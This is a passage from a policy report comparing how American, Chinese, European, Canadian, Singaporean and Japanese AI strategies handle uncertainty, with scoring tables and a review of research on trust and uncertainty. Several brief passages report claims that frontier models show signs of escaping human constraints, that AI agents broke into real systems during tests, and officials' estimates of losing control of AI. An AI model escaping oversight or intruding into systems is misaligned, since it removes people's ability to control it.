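Some American officials have stronger views about AI's dangers than these documents express. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance…* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former government officials put the chance that humanity will lose control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department. The survey doesn't show how common such views are in government, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. No American strategy includes a comparable estimate, though a 10% chance of losing control would be an extraordinary entry in any government's risk register.

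The administration has started to look at the question. Trump issued an order on advanced AI in June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) and another in September. The vice president presented the second order along with an agreement with companies, and praised cooperation with them rather than regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump then chose four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting, in October, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). It also told one of its leaders, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

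Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force, unlike the Pentagon committee, has no basis in statute. A president can therefore start or drop it quickly, while only Congress can release the committee from its January deadline. Michael serves on both bodies. He sits on the committee as the under secretary for research and engineering, and he told the Senate in May that the Pentagon's AI office had moved under his leadership. His dual role could help the two reports agree, but it could also mean that one busy person shapes both.

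Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported in November that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Until now, superintelligence has meant AI far more capable than people, which may or may not arrive. If officials apply the word to the chatbots they already use, they lose a convenient way to ask when such AI might arrive and what they would do about it.

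### China's targets for adoption

In August 2025, a month after the American plan, the State Council (2025) issued guidance on its "AI Plus" initiative, a drive to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and society. The guidance covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It sets three dates:

| Year | Goal |
|---|---|
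| 2027 | More than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents; deep use of AI in the six fields |
| 2030 | More than 90% adoption; AI a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | A fully developed "intelligent economy" and "smart society" |

In 2017 the same body had promised scientific breakthroughs, which no government can schedule. Adoption is easier to steer, because officials can subsidise devices and order public offices to use them. The target doesn't depend much on how good AI becomes. The guidance classes AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables as smart devices, so Chinese consumers could probably meet the target by replacing their old phones, even if AI progress stopped. The guidance also does not specify whether the 70% refers to people, firms or devices, which makes it easier still for officials to declare success.

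The weakness of such a target is that its effects depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress slows, as in one of the OECD's scenarios, 90% adoption in 2030 would be a convenience, but if progress continues at its current pace, it might put millions of people out of work. The State Council sets the same target for both cases. It asks officials to assess risks to employment and steer money towards areas that create jobs, but it doesn't suggest that they might slow adoption if job losses were large.

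The guidance leaves methods much more open than goals. The State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration", which avoids relying on a single technical approach. It calls for national pilot bases where companies can try out AI applications, "social experiments" with AI, and rules that tolerate trial and error. In Chinese policy, this tolerance usually means that officials and managers aren't penalized for honest failures. Local governments are to adapt the initiative to their own conditions, and the best practices are to spread. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* describes this approach to governance as flexible and tiered.

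Local trials are a good way to learn under uncertainty if the failures are local too. If a city tries AI tutors and finds that pupils learn less, it can stop, and other cities can learn from the result. Trials reveal less about dangers that appear only at scale, such as the loss of many entry-level jobs at once, or about a single model that spreads beyond its operators' control. They also test how to adopt AI after the decision to adopt it has been made. A follow-up for factories, CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, likewise calls for selecting 1,000 model enterprises for others to learn from, but not for finding places where AI does not help.

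One paragraph deals with risk, listing black-box models (those whose workings nobody can inspect), hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It calls for systems of "AI technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". These measures are sensible, but the listed risks are already familiar from today's chatbots. Elsewhere the State Council wants AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable", but does not mention that it might not.

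### Two other Chinese texts

AI Plus is guidance from China's cabinet that provinces and ministries must carry out, with the state planning commission coordinating. It is not a law and leaves them wide discretion. The 15th five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, ranks higher because the Party's Central Committee sets its direction and the national legislature approves it.

In its recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Central Committee endorsed AI Plus, called for China to take the lead in industrial applications of AI, and asked for better laws, standards and ethical rules. It also described the coming years as a period with a growing number of factors that are hard to foresee. But this remark was about China's overall situation, and the committee did not repeat it in the passage on AI or explain which developments in AI are hard to foresee.

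Chinese law requires the government to evaluate a five-year plan halfway through, which gives officials a scheduled chance to reconsider the AI passages around 2028. AI Plus has no such review. If the government wants to change the plan, it must seek approval from the legislature's standing committee. The review date is fixed regardless of how fast AI advances, so the plan might not be formally revised until two years after a surprise in 2026, although ministries can issue new rules at any time.

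The most striking Chinese text has the least authority of the three. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

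The *Qiushi* essay is not binding and has no budget. It matters because the Party controls the journal, and the editors would probably not have printed such a warning if the leadership considered the subject off limits. Officials who share the worry can now cite the essay. But it appeared 15 months after AI Plus, in a year when AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, so some of the contrast between the two texts may come from their dates rather than from the kind of document. The next State Council guidance on AI will be better evidence of whether the warning has reached the people who set targets.

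The two countries discuss the most advanced AI in different places. The United States mentions AGI in a binding law but not in its main AI strategy. In China, a journal has discussed losing control of AI, but the main strategy and the Party's recommendations for the five-year plan don't mention it. The American arrangement is formally stronger because the law requires a report, but it requires the Pentagon only to study the problem.

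### The scores

| Headline strategy | Hedged | Scenario-based | Adaptive | Total | Passage that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Action Plan, July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels" |
| China, AI Plus, August 2025 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | "AI technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response systems" |

The American plan gets one point for hedging, for the phrase "unforeseen risks". Its passage on poorly understood models is about how existing systems behave, not what future ones will be able to do, so only a generous reader would give it a second point. The scenario-based points come from the research hub's planned scenarios, which the plan mentions but doesn't describe, and from the condition that America "currently leads". Two of the three adaptive points are for the named labour statistics, and the third is for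 a promise to keep adapting the military's use of AI based on regular comparisons with rivals.

AI Plus gets one point each for its several technical paths, its monitoring systems, and its promise of "dynamic" and "agile" governance. A strict reader would not give the first point, because supporting several approaches is not quite the same as saying that AI could develop in several ways. China's 2017 plan scored 4, mainly because, unlike the newer AI Plus guidance, it provided for yearly evaluations and named AI's uncertainty as a challenge.

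### Does a race leave room for doubt?

The American score does not fit well with a common view of race language. On this view, a government that describes AI as a race assumes, without argument, that everyone is on the same course, that there is a finish line, and that the first to cross it gets the prize. Anyone who questions these assumptions would then seem to be arguing for slowing down.

Parts of the American record fit this well. The Action Plan invokes the space race, which had a clear finish when astronauts walked on the Moon, but the plan offers no equivalent for AI. In its opening statement, Trump wants to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, and a lead that the country must maintain forever has no finish line. Both parties use the language of a race. At the May hearing, Slotkin compared AI to the nuclear race and refused to give in to people who see a "dark cloud over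 this race".

The assumption about the prize depends heavily on the pace of progress, which the plan doesn't discuss. Suppose Slotkin's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lead is right. If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every seven months, the leader's AI can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the follower's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's AI can handle tasks three to ten times as long. If progress stalls, the follower catches up and the lead disappears. The same lead in months could therefore be decisive or worthless, so Banks was right to ask whether it would last.

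In a race, officials can also settle a disagreement about values before anyone has looked at the evidence. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He could be right, but the size of both risks is unknown, and the memo came out before the deadline for setting up the Pentagon's new committee.

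The usual reply is that setting a goal doesn't mean predicting that it will be met. A president who says that America must win may privately think it could lose, and the introduction to the Action Plan even says that the opportunity is "ours to seize, or to lose". The same reply applies to much of AI Plus. In CSET's English translation of the State Council guidance, adoption "will exceed 70%", which sounds like a prediction. But the Chinese sentence has no word for "will", as in the 2017 plan.

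A strategy's statement can be defended as a goal rather than a forecast only if it concerns something a government can try to bring about. "We must win" is a goal, but the claims that winning will bring a golden age and that AI will not replace workers are forecasts about what AI will do. Readers also confuse goals with forecasts. When AI Plus came out, the Chinese technology outlet Synced (2025) announced, "In ten years, China will be fully AI-ized." A provincial official or an investor who plans around that sentence is treating a goal as a forecast, whether or not it was intended as one.

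The scores do not show that strategies express less doubt when they describe AI as a race between countries. The American plan is full of such language, yet it scores twice as high as AI Plus, which names no rival. But Trump's 2019 order, which also put American leadership first, scored 0. With so few documents, the differences could easily come from their length or from who wrote them.

In the American texts, rivalry seems to encourage only some kinds of doubt. The Action Plan asks for intelligence on foreign frontier projects and for regular comparisons of how fast other countries' security services adopt AI, and Banks's frank letter is entirely about China. Officials in a race have more reason to ask how fast the other side is moving than to ask what would show that the race was a mistake. The clearest evidence of a mistake would be signs that the leading systems were escaping control,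 since a country would then gain little by having them first. The *Qiushi* essay claims that such signs already exist. Neither government's strategy names a finding that would lead it to slow down.

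## What do the strategies of the European Union, Canada, Singapore and Japan say about uncertainty?

American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, so the American and Chinese governments have some influence over how fast AI advances. The European Union, Canada, Singapore and Japan have much less. Each has its own AI developers, but their businesses and ministries rely heavily on foreign models, chips or data centres. Their governments therefore have to plan for a technology whose course is mostly set elsewhere.

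### The European Union's single forecast

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) acknowledges that the full impact of AI "is still unfolding", but it expresses much more certainty about what AI will be able to do. It notes that in two years models moved from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents, then states, "This trend will continue." It forecasts that the next generation of models will bring "a leap in capabilities" towards AGI. It gives no date for AGI, no conditions on which the forecast depends, and no other way that progress might go.

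The forecast supports the Commission's plan for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres for training frontier models, for which it hopes to raise 20 billion euros. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced processors, at least four times as many as the EU's existing AI supercomputers. If progress slowed, or if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer processors, Europe would need less of this capacity. Officials mention that training has become more efficient but say frontier models still need vast amounts of computing. That was a reasonable judgement in 2025, but they don't explain what they would do with the gigafactories if it stopped being true.

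Long lead times make the forecast matter more. According to the Commission, permits for a European data centre often take more than 48 months. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every seven months, it will grow more than a hundredfold in that time. The Commission plans to speed up permits and at least triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, but it will still have to decide what to build long before it knows what AI will look like when the data centres open.

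The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) followed in October. It is mainly about getting European businesses to use AI, which only 13.5% of them did then. The strategy again describes current advances as "paving the way" towards AGI and again gives no date. Unlike the US Congress, the Commission defines the term, but its definition had changed since April, when it described AGI as AI that matches human capabilities on "highly complex and diverse tasks". The October strategy defines it as AI that can perform any cognitive task that people can. A system that excelled at most office work but was very poor at some other cognitive task might meet the April definition but would not meet the October one.

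The October strategy is better on monitoring. The Commission promised an AI Observatory by the second quarter of 2026, with indicators of how AI affects each industry and the labour market. The observatory would draw on official statistics about how many firms use AI, and its findings would inform policymakers' decisions. These indicators are signposts, but they measure AI's spread through Europe, not what the best models can do. A sudden advance in a Californian laboratory would appear in them only after European firms had bought the resulting products and reported using them in a survey.

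Officials also promise that the October strategy will be "continuously updated and extended", but they give no date. Their example is adding new sectors, such as finance and tourism, which would broaden the strategy without any review of its forecast.

The Commission argued in April that the EU should gain experience with its AI Act before considering any new AI law. This is a sensible way to learn whether rules work, but AI capabilities might jump before the EU has that experience. The act does have its own review clauses, though, and the EU has since amended it through the Digital Omnibus.

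In 2025, then, EU officials made a forecast and set no date for reviewing it, the reverse of their plan of 2018.

### Canada's targets for 2031 and 2034

Canada's government is much more open about what it does not know. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Prime Minister Mark Carney presented in June 2026 as *AI for All*, contains perhaps the plainest admission of uncertainty in any of the seven jurisdictions' headline strategies: "AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate." It also lists some of the uncertainties, namely how AI will affect jobs, privacy, security and public institutions. It concludes that the government will "continue to review and update this plan", but does not say when or what would prompt it to do so.

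The Canadian government doesn't say how long its AI strategy lasts, and published descriptions differ. The Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) reported that it covers the next ten years, while a description published by Legal 500, a guide to law firms, called it a five-year plan. The targets for jobs and a public supercomputer are set for 2031 and the target for business adoption for 2034, so the strategy reaches at most eight years ahead. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) called it "light on timelines and details".

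Canada's targets show what its government assumes about AI in the early 2030s more clearly than the text of its strategy does. Officials want the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and they expect adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. Both figures are based on AI being a tool that workers use. The strategy has no scenario like Britain's Transformation Economy, in which wide adoption comes with high unemployment. Officials plan to track AI's effects on the labour market through a Statistics Canada programme and to retrain mid-career workers, but they set no level of job losses at which they would reconsider the adoption target. They never mention AGI, and come closest in a short profile of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI, where they refer to keeping "increasingly capable AI" in line with human interests.

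In two places, Canadian officials start with a range of estimates and end up with one number. They cite forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by between 0.3% and 1.1% a year, even without the strategy. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 3% and nearly 12%. But the list of outcomes at the front of the strategy has a single figure for the economy, a gain of 3% of GDP. Officials also write that estimates of Canada's need for AI computing vary, but they give only one, 5.5 gigawatts by 2030.

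### Why Singapore rewrote its strategy

Singapore has published three versions of its strategy since 2019, and officials have attributed each one partly to changes in the technology. *AI in the Public Service* (2025), an article in ETHOS, a journal for Singapore's civil servants, traces the 2019 strategy to breakthroughs in the early 2010s, such as computer vision. Officials responded with a small number of specialised projects, and they were confident about the result. At the launch, according to EDB's *Singapore maps out route to becoming AI powerhouse*, Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat said Singapore aimed to be a leader in developing and deploying AI by 2030.

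The government replaced that strategy in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. It explains in *National AI Strategy 2.0*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, that it did so because AI had become more powerful and accessible and people had become more worried about its safety and security. In ETHOS's *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), Chan and Tay describe a "marked shift" from treating AI as a specialist tool for certain sectors to treating it as something for the whole economy. The old strategy, built around five projects, had little to offer once a single model could draft letters, write software and answer patients' questions.

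The tone also changed in the Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), which states that "no party has full sight of the risks that might emerge". It mentions fears of losing control of AI and of existential risk, and says the government is open to all perspectives on them. It concludes that regulators should stay flexible because people will discover the risks only by experimenting. Like China's local trials, this approach works less well for dangers that appear only at scale. The strategy covers three to five years, and officials promised to review its 15 actions continually.

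The Government of Singapore did so in May 2026, before the shortest of those periods had run out, by publishing an update. The minister in charge, Josephine Teo, writes in the foreword that officials had known in 2023 that "the ground would keep shifting". For each of ten policy areas, the update sets out what the government planned in 2023, what has happened since, and what it will do now. Much of this is a list of achievements, but unlike Britain's review of its Action Plan, the format requires officials to set their old reasoning beside later events.

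Singapore's plans for computing show the benefit of revising a strategy. In 2023 officials saw the worldwide shortage of AI chips as the main obstacle and set out to bring in as many as they could. By 2026 chips were easier to get, and the tighter limits were Singapore's energy supply, land and climate commitments, so the new priority is AI that uses fewer resources. Officials also describe the future supply of computing as "uncertain". They plan to combine a new supercomputer at home with cloud services and partner centres abroad, so that they can expand as needed. This is more cautious than the European approach, because a government can stop renting capacity more easily than it can reverse an investment in a gigafactory. It also leaves Singapore vulnerable if foreign providers have no spare capacity.

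Officials write that they revised the priorities partly to support the "elevated ambitions" of a new National AI Council, which the prime minister began to chair in February 2026. The update might therefore have happened even if AI had not changed.

Singapore's regulators issued guidance on generative AI in 2024 and on AI agents in 2026. They use voluntary frameworks to "test our assumptions" before deciding whether to legislate, and are now considering whether Singapore needs a general AI law. But the update ends with only a "commitment to adapt as the frontier moves", without a measure of where the frontier is or a date for the next version.

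### Japan's yearly plan

Japan is the only one of the four with a fixed timetable for revising its strategy. Its parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that requires the government to have a basic plan. The AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, drafts the plan and any changes to it, and the cabinet then approves them. The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and committed in it to revising the plan every year for the time being.

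Parliament requires the government to have a plan, but the cabinet decided to revise it every year, so a later cabinet could drop the yearly revision without changing the law. The commitment is still much firmer than Canada's, because anyone can check whether ministers have revised the plan on time. The first revision is due by the end of 2026.

Japan's history shows why a formal commitment to revision is useful. Japan updated its strategy in 2021 and 2022, then published no new full strategy for more than three and a half years, although officials issued interim papers and guidelines. Its habit of frequent revision lapsed when AI was changing fastest, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

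The yearly date, like that of the halfway review of China's five-year plan, is fixed regardless of events in AI. If a model released in January makes the plan obsolete, the timetable allows ministers to wait until December, though it doesn't stop them from acting sooner.

### The scores

| Document | Hedged | Scenario-based | Adaptive | Total | Named signpost | Date for revision | Passage that decided it |
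|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Continent, April 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None | None | "This trend will continue" |
| EU, Apply AI, October 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Firms' use of AI, by sector | None | "continuously updated and extended" |
| Canada, AI for All, June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | None | None | "faster than any strategy can anticipate" |
| Singapore, December 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | None | None | "no party has full sight of the risks" |
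| Singapore, May 2026 update | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | None | None | "commitment to adapt as the frontier moves" |
| Japan, AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | None | Every year | A revision every year for the time being |

Several of these scores could move by a point. A lenient reader would give the first EU plan a point for hedging because it describes AI's impact as "still unfolding", but that phrase is not quite an admission that anything is unknown. Canada earned its scenario-based points for its productivity range and for recognising that a foreign government could cut off the platforms it relies on. The range is numerical, which would normally earn full marks, but it describes the economy and not the course of AI. Singapore earned its scenario-based points in 2026 for the uncertain supply of computing and a brief warning that a few firms, workers and countries could pull far ahead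 of the rest. Japan's score is based on the plan's main provisions and its revision clause, so it may be too low.

### Long plans and short ones

Canadian officials write frankly that they cannot foresee the future, but they set targets for 2034 without a date for a review. Japanese ministers write less about doubt, and their strategy scores half as high as Canada's, but it looks likely to change sooner because they have committed to replacing it within a year.

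A one-year plan needs little hedging, because its assumptions only have to hold for a year and later plans can cover the 2030s. A low score therefore means less for a short plan than for a long one, so each plan's length should appear next to its score.

If surprises come at random and officials respond only in the next edition of a strategy, the average wait for a response is half the time between editions. That is six months for a yearly plan. It is about 15 months for Singapore, whose two latest versions came out 29 months apart, and more than two years for Canada, which published its strategies in 2017, 2022 and 2026. These figures are rough because officials can act between editions. Officials also finish drafting some time before they publish, so even a new edition is slightly out of date.

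Canada's record also suggests that its current AI strategy will be replaced before the 2034 target date. Canadian governments have replaced their AI strategy every four or five years, without a timetable. Long plans are often replaced early in this way, and the main thing missing is advance notice of the change. The current strategy sets a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, but it sets no date for the government to review the plan.

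Canadian officials reasonably defend this design by saying that the strategy's broad aims, such as trust and sovereignty, should endure while the measures that serve them "must adapt as the world changes". A company deciding whether to build a data centre, or a college planning a four-year degree, needs some assurance that policy will not change every December. But the 2031 and 2034 targets are guesses about how quickly a particular technology will spread and what it will do to jobs, not broad aims, so a review should revisit them.

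Replacing a strategy frequently has drawbacks too. Drafting takes up the time of the few officials who understand AI, and a yearly deadline can lead ministers to write a new foreword without revisiting the assumptions. Singapore's strategy sets old plans beside later events, which makes it easier to notice when assumptions haven't been revisited. A yearly plan would probably benefit from the same layout.

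The EU, by contrast, adds documents faster than it replaces them. The April plan already listed the October strategy as a future step, along with separate plans for data, cloud computing, skills and science, so the strategy was not a response to six months of AI progress. Having so many documents lets officials change one without touching the rest, but the forecast that justified the gigafactories remains in place unless someone revisits it.

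### Does dependence on foreign models make governments more open?

There are good reasons to expect a government whose companies do not lead in AI to admit uncertainty. It has little to lose by doing so, because it has less to boast about and few people will blame it for failing to predict what a laboratory in San Francisco does next. It also has less information than the American government about unreleased models, so it has more reason to be uncertain.

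But dependence also gives governments a reason to sound certain. To persuade taxpayers to spend billions on catching up, officials have to argue that the frontier will still be worth reaching when the money is spent. The European Commission makes its confident forecast in the same section where it asks for gigafactories. Singapore's government has mostly chosen to attract foreign AI companies rather than compete with them, so it can call the future uncertain without undermining its own plans.

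The scores don't show whether dependence on foreign technology makes a strategy more open about uncertainty. The latest documents from the EU, Canada, Singapore and Japan average 4.25 points and the current American and Chinese strategies average 4.5, but six documents are too few for that difference to mean anything. Changes within each country are more informative. Canada's 2017 strategy and Singapore's 2019 strategy both scored 0, even though both countries already relied on foreign technology. Their scores rose after 2022, when language models surprised nearly everyone. That surprise therefore explains the new openness better than dependence does, although governments have also become more aware of how dependent they are.

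Dependence on foreign AI seems to affect which uncertainty governments write about. Carney has warned that "AI could be weaponised against us" if Canada keeps relying on technology it does not own, the Global Government Forum reports. Canadian officials write that dependence on foreign models gives others leverage, especially in government and defence. The European Commission likewise warns that other countries could weaponise Europe's reliance on foreign AI. These doubts concern whether Canadians and Europeans will keep access to the best models, and on what terms. They are well founded, and they lead to measures such as public supercomputers and joint projects with allies.

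These governments are uncertain about more than their access to foreign AI. A Canadian supercomputer would help if the United States restricted exports of AI services, but Canada's government still would not know whether the next generation of models will replace accountants or merely help them. Worrying about access can even distract it from that question, because it then treats foreign AI as something valuable that Canada might lose rather than something whose effects nobody can predict. The strategies also don't fully prepare for a loss of access. None of the four governments names an event, such as an American company delaying the release of a model in Europe or Canada by six months, that would trigger a prearranged response.

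## Why do governments leave uncertainty out of their strategies?

Governments can evidently choose to admit uncertainty even when their ministers have investors to attract and budgets to defend. Canada and Singapore, whose ministers still faced those pressures, admit much more of it in their latest AI strategies than in their first. Sometimes governments leave uncertainty out because nobody raised it. Canada's 2017 strategy was mostly a grant for researchers, so its drafters had little reason to ask when AGI might arrive. But many drafters who do write about the future of AI choose confident wording, and there are several competing explanations.

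### Writing to persuade

The main purpose of a headline strategy is to persuade. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied how European governments do this. They read 22 strategies (1,068 pages) published between September 2017 and February 2020 by 21 countries, all EU members except Norway and Iceland. One of the researchers also sat on three committees drafting strategies over six months, and the team interviewed three policy advisers who had worked on such documents.

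The advisers said that a strategy should justify later action by presenting AI as inevitable but guided by values, and one spoke of creating "something like a political mandate for action". They were writing for companies, campaigners and the public as well as for ministries, and officials turned the texts into videos and press briefings. One adviser recalled a president who imposed the rhetoric. Another wanted to calm media "hysteria" about AI. Discussing how AI progress might stall would weaken the mandate, and discussing how AI might escape control would alarm the press, so drafters with these aims probably see little use in either.

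Bucher and colleagues found three recurring narratives in the texts. Drafters attach values such as fairness to AI. They also connect it with national pride and daily life, as when Czech officials point out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". Finally, they alternate between hope and fear. The Belgian strategy says that AI "can set us free", then warns that Belgium is "at risk of falling behind". According to the researchers, this alternation creates urgency by making waiting look dangerous and action look worthwhile.

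The Belgian passage has the mixture of inevitability and choice that Bareis and Katzenbach noticed. Belgians can decide whether to invest, but the drafters assume that AI will deliver the promised benefits. Doubts about the technology would make investment seem less urgent, because a reader who thinks AI may disappoint has a good reason to wait.

The study is better evidence of how drafters try to create urgency than of whether they succeed. The researchers did not measure what readers felt or check whether the more emotional strategies attracted more investment. Their evidence that drafters create urgency on purpose comes from three interviews and one colleague's committee work. In most strategies, their software for counting emotional language found mainly neutral or positive sentences and some negative ones. Italy's warnings seemed especially strong, but the researchers read the Italian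 strategy through an online translation tool, which could have changed its tone.

Bucher and colleagues also discuss a less flattering motive, avoiding blame, which Guenduez and Mettler had suggested earlier. A minister who repeats what other governments have written is hard to blame if it turns out to be wrong, because those governments made the same mistake. An unusual admission of doubt gives opponents something to quote. The researcher's informal observations on the committees fit this explanation.

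### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Officials may also fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting doubt reduces trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a vague warning that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

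The vague warning reduced trust much more than the range, which had little effect. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics in 12 countries, and again in Britain. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much lower trust was than among people who saw no uncertainty.

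| Experiments | Number, with range | Number, with vague warning | Source, with range | Source, with vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments pooled | 0.15 | 0.55 | No clear fall | 0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 10,519 people in 12 countries | 0.11 | 0.19 | No clear fall | 0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 2,309 people in Britain | No clear fall | 0.25 | No clear fall | No clear fall |

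A fall of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average person who read the vague warning did. For a fall of 0.15, that share is about 56%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In an experiment on immigration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In the online experiments, adding only the word "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of doubt. A minister who relies on one such word therefore avoids losing trust but doesn't make the public aware of the uncertainty.

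AI strategies are about the future, so the British COVID experiment is the most relevant. Some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, and some of those also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Seeing the range did not clearly reduce their trust, even though its top was nearly twice the central figure. The two research teams overlap, so the studies are not fully independent. Kerr and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a range for future COVID deaths did lower general trust in scientists. In their own experiments, admitting uncertainty never raised trust. But *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from work for the EU's food safety authority, describes the evidence as mixed and includes findings that openness can increase confidence.

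These results suggest that the safest way to admit doubt is to give a numerical range, but under deep uncertainty officials drafting an AI strategy often have no range they can defend. They are left with general statements that resemble the vague warning, such as Canada's admission that AI is outpacing strategies. When officials do have a range, they have much less excuse for leaving it out. Canada's government, for example, could probably have put its range of productivity forecasts at the front of its strategy, instead of a single figure for the economy, with little downside.

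The experiments also can't show whether a government that hedged would keep more trust after a surprise than one that sounded confident, which is the comparison a minister most needs. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading, before they could see a confident forecast fail. They also didn't hear an opposition politician call the uncertainty a sign of incompetence. Fear of losing trust is therefore a reasonable motive for avoiding vague statements of doubt, but a poor reason to leave out a numerical range.

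### The reward for a single number

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term *incredible certitude* for predictions that analysts state with more confidence than their evidence supports. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that analysts do this because scientists reward strong new findings and an impatient public rewards simple analyses that lead to a clear recommendation. Analysts who want influence are therefore tempted to make assumptions they can't defend.

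One of Manski's examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. In March 2010 its director wrote that two health care bills would together reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The letter gave no range, as Manski points out in a VoxEU article, although the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond. The economist Alan Auerbach had written that, for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest figure could often be half or twice the official one. By that standard, the $138 billion could have been anything from $69 billion to $276 billion. Politicians from both parties and most journalists accepted the official figure.

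In 2017 the CBO warned that its estimate for another health care bill was uncertain and explained why, but it still printed a single figure of $337 billion. If members of Congress react like the people in the trust experiments, describing the uncertainty in words alongside a single figure was the worse way to admit it.

The CBO has reasons to give single estimates instead of ranges. A former director told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased with ranges. When an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range, he is supposed to have replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." According to the National Academies, Manski has also speculated that CBO analysts think members of Congress can't cope with uncertainty, or that the analysts don't want to endanger the office's reputation for impartiality.

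Much of the evidence that politicians want certainty is anecdotal, as Manski (2018) admits in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*. He doubts that most people need certainty. Surveys suggest that at most 4% to 7% of people ever have the anxiety disorder that includes a severe intolerance of uncertainty, but this is weak evidence, because a politician without the disorder can still find ranges of estimates inconvenient. British practice is better evidence that politicians can accept ranges. The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as a spread of probabilities in 1996, and the British government later required departments to give upper and lower estimates of the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

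Rules that require analysts to communicate uncertainty do not always work. The code for official statistics in England and Wales tells statisticians to communicate uncertainty clearly, yet *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes their practice as limited and not very prominent. Doubt can also disappear after analysts have expressed it. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews with people involved in the British debate about a minimum price for alcohol. The modellers knew the danger of sounding too certain, but many interviewees thought the uncertainty had not come across. One academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted them to mention that the number came from a model. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, decision-makers may choose to act with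 exaggerated confidence because it helps them win political arguments.

This may be partly why the British scenario reports express doubts about AI much more fully than the Action Plan, which was written to make a case. Manski's account fits AI strategies less well in another respect, since few of them contain a single official forecast like a CBO score. Their certainty is mostly in their narrative, but a simple narrative probably brings much the same rewards as a single forecast.

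Officials can also keep uncertainty out by asking a question that doesn't raise it. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) compares two American reports from 2025. Five scientists known for contrarian views wrote one for the Energy Department and stressed the cost of cutting emissions. Sixteen researchers wrote the other for the National Academies, which had asked them whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans. The researchers answered yes, with strong evidence, but the question did not require them to estimate how large the damage would be or what it would cost to prevent. Similarly, an official asked to explain how a country can lead in AI may never need to consider whether leading will be worth the money.

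### When doubt is useful

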